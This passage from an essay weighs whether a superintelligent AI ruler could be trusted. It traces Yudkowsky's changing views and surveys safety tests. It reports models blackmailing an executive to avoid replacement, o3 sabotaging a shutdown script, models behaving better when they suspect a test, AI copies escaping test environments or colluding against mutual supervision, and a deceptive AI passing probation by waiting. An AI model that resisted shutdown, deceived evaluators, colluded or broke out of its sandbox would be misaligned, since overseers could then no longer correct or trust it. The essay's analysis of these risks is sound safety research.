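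The comparison seems too pessimistic. A taxi driver can be very good at reaching the airport and still stop when the passenger asks him to, without having to believe anything false. As Thorstad says about people and banks, an agent can have more than one goal, and respect for other people's decisions can be one of them. But the driver loses only a fare by stopping. Stopping would be much harder if he thought a thousand people would die unless he reached the airport, and a ruler would often have to make decisions of that kind.

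People could try to avoid the choice by putting the AI on probation. They might keep the switch for fifty years and give it up only if nothing had gone wrong. This would be a good way to find honest mistakes, such as the faulty test for who counts as a person. It wouldn't work against an AI that wanted to rule and was clever enough to wait, because that AI would also behave perfectly for fifty years. It also wouldn't show how the AI would handle questions that first came up after probation ended.

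They could also have several AIs supervise one another, as Rost suggests. *AGI Ruin* gives an example of how this could fail. An AI that secretly wants to make paperclips has to check the designs of one that secretly wants to make staples. The two might do better by agreeing to divide the universe between them than by exposing each other to humans. This assumes that each AI could check whether the other would keep its promise. They might not be able to, but it would be unwise to rely entirely on the AIs being unable to trust each other.

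### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the Singularity Institute wanted to build a safe, advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. In 2001 Yudkowsky said he hoped the result would be the best world that the laws of physics and individual rights would allow.

Yudkowsky later sounded much more worried. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan some years before *AGI Ruin*, he said that outcomes would not be good by default, though hard work could make them good. He had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had given it too many meanings. He still thought that someone with enough knowledge could pick out, from all the possible AIs, one that didn't want to hurt us.

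Horgan also asked Yudkowsky what he would do as King of the World. Yudkowsky's plans included a research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where people could work on AI without publishing results that helped everyone else build it. He didn't see how any law he could reasonably pass would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers.

By the time he wrote *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had almost no hope that such a project would succeed in time. In 2001 he had held that the AI should be at least as good as anything a human would come up with. In *AGI Ruin* he would gladly accept an AI that could carry out one enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He argued that people normally learn to build difficult things by failing and trying again, but that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

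*AGI Ruin* also rejects the idea that everyone could simply decide not to build AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful companies and governments held back together, they would only gain time, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call for something close to that halt. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want governments to ban the publication of research into more powerful AI techniques. Yudkowsky, who once told supporters to evade regulation, has therefore changed his mind about it as well as about AI.

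He clearly no longer believes that people can safely build a superintelligence any time soon. He has also moved away from his 2001 view that "fear of minds-in-general is unfounded". That sentence was about the human instinct to abuse power, and he may still think that an AI wouldn't have it. But he now expects nearly any superintelligence to be deadly by default, because power would be useful to it and people would be in its way.

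He may still think a well-made superintelligence would be good. In *AGI Ruin* he says none of the difficulties he lists is impossible to overcome in principle. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that explained which simple ideas really worked. The warning in the 2025 book is about AIs built with "anything remotely like current techniques". He has also suggested that people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, and then solve the problem. In 1999 he had rejected uploading, another way of improving human minds, because it would take too long.

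Critics of the Sysop can therefore cite Yudkowsky to support the claim that nobody knows how to build one safely, but not the claim that living under one that worked would be wrong. The claim that power wouldn't corrupt a good AI could also still be true, since he later feared an AI that never had the right goals.

### How current AI systems behave

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of sixteen models from several companies. In the best-known version, each model handled email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which makes GPT-4o's good answer to Thorstad less reassuring.

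Anthropic had designed the story so that blackmail was the easiest way out, and the company said it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. The models may also have detected that the story was artificial. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it described the situation as real, and in only about 7% of those in which it called it a probable test. If that pattern holds more generally, tests make models look better behaved than they are.

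Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested shutdown more directly in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). It gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow the shutdown, and much more often without that instruction. The models from Anthropic and Google obeyed the explicit instruction every time. This suggests that training can make a large difference and that capable models don't inevitably resist shutdown.

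Anthropic's later models have also done better. In September 2025 the company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in tests like the one with the executive. But the model also wrote fairly often that it seemed to be being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity corresponding to this suspicion, it behaved somewhat worse. Some of the improvement was probably real, but it is hard to tell how much.

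In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. An ordinary goal could be enough to cause such an incident. Suppose many copies of an AI are taking a cybersecurity test, and another company's computers hold information about how it is scored. Breaking in would improve their scores, so the copies might try it even if they didn't hate anyone or enjoy power.

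If the copies also managed to cooperate despite their designers' efforts to keep them apart, that would weaken the case for plans in which many AIs supervise one another. AIs from different companies with different training might find it harder to cooperate.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what its instructions authorised. This is the kind of failure that would matter most in a Sysop, whose subjects would depend on it to block coercion and otherwise leave them alone. The decision is also evidence that people can still correct AI systems, at least when a company tests them before release and is willing to lose money.

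### From current models to a ruler

None of these systems is close to being a superintelligence, so the results don't apply directly to one. The bad results show that companies can't yet reliably make their models obey, and that an AI can resort to harmful means even if nobody trained it to want power. They don't show that the problem will get worse as models improve. Some of the misbehaviour may come from confusion about the instructions or from imitating stories about rogue machines, and a more capable model with better training might misbehave less.

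The good results are harder to rely on. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems appear only when an AI is intelligent enough to deceive its programmers or has a real chance of defeating them. Researchers can simulate that chance, but a model may recognise the simulation, and a patch that works there may fail in the real case. Good results are still some evidence, because a model that blackmails people in tests is surely a worse candidate than one that doesn't. But no test so far has given a model a realistic opportunity to take over the world and checked whether it declined.

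Even a perfect test score would not rule out a large risk in making an AI a permanent ruler. If an AI passes all of 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. A ruler that failed at that rate and faced one comparable temptation a day would have about a 10% chance of giving in during its first year. The true rate could be much lower, but showing that would take millions of tests, and they would have to resemble the situations the ruler would face.
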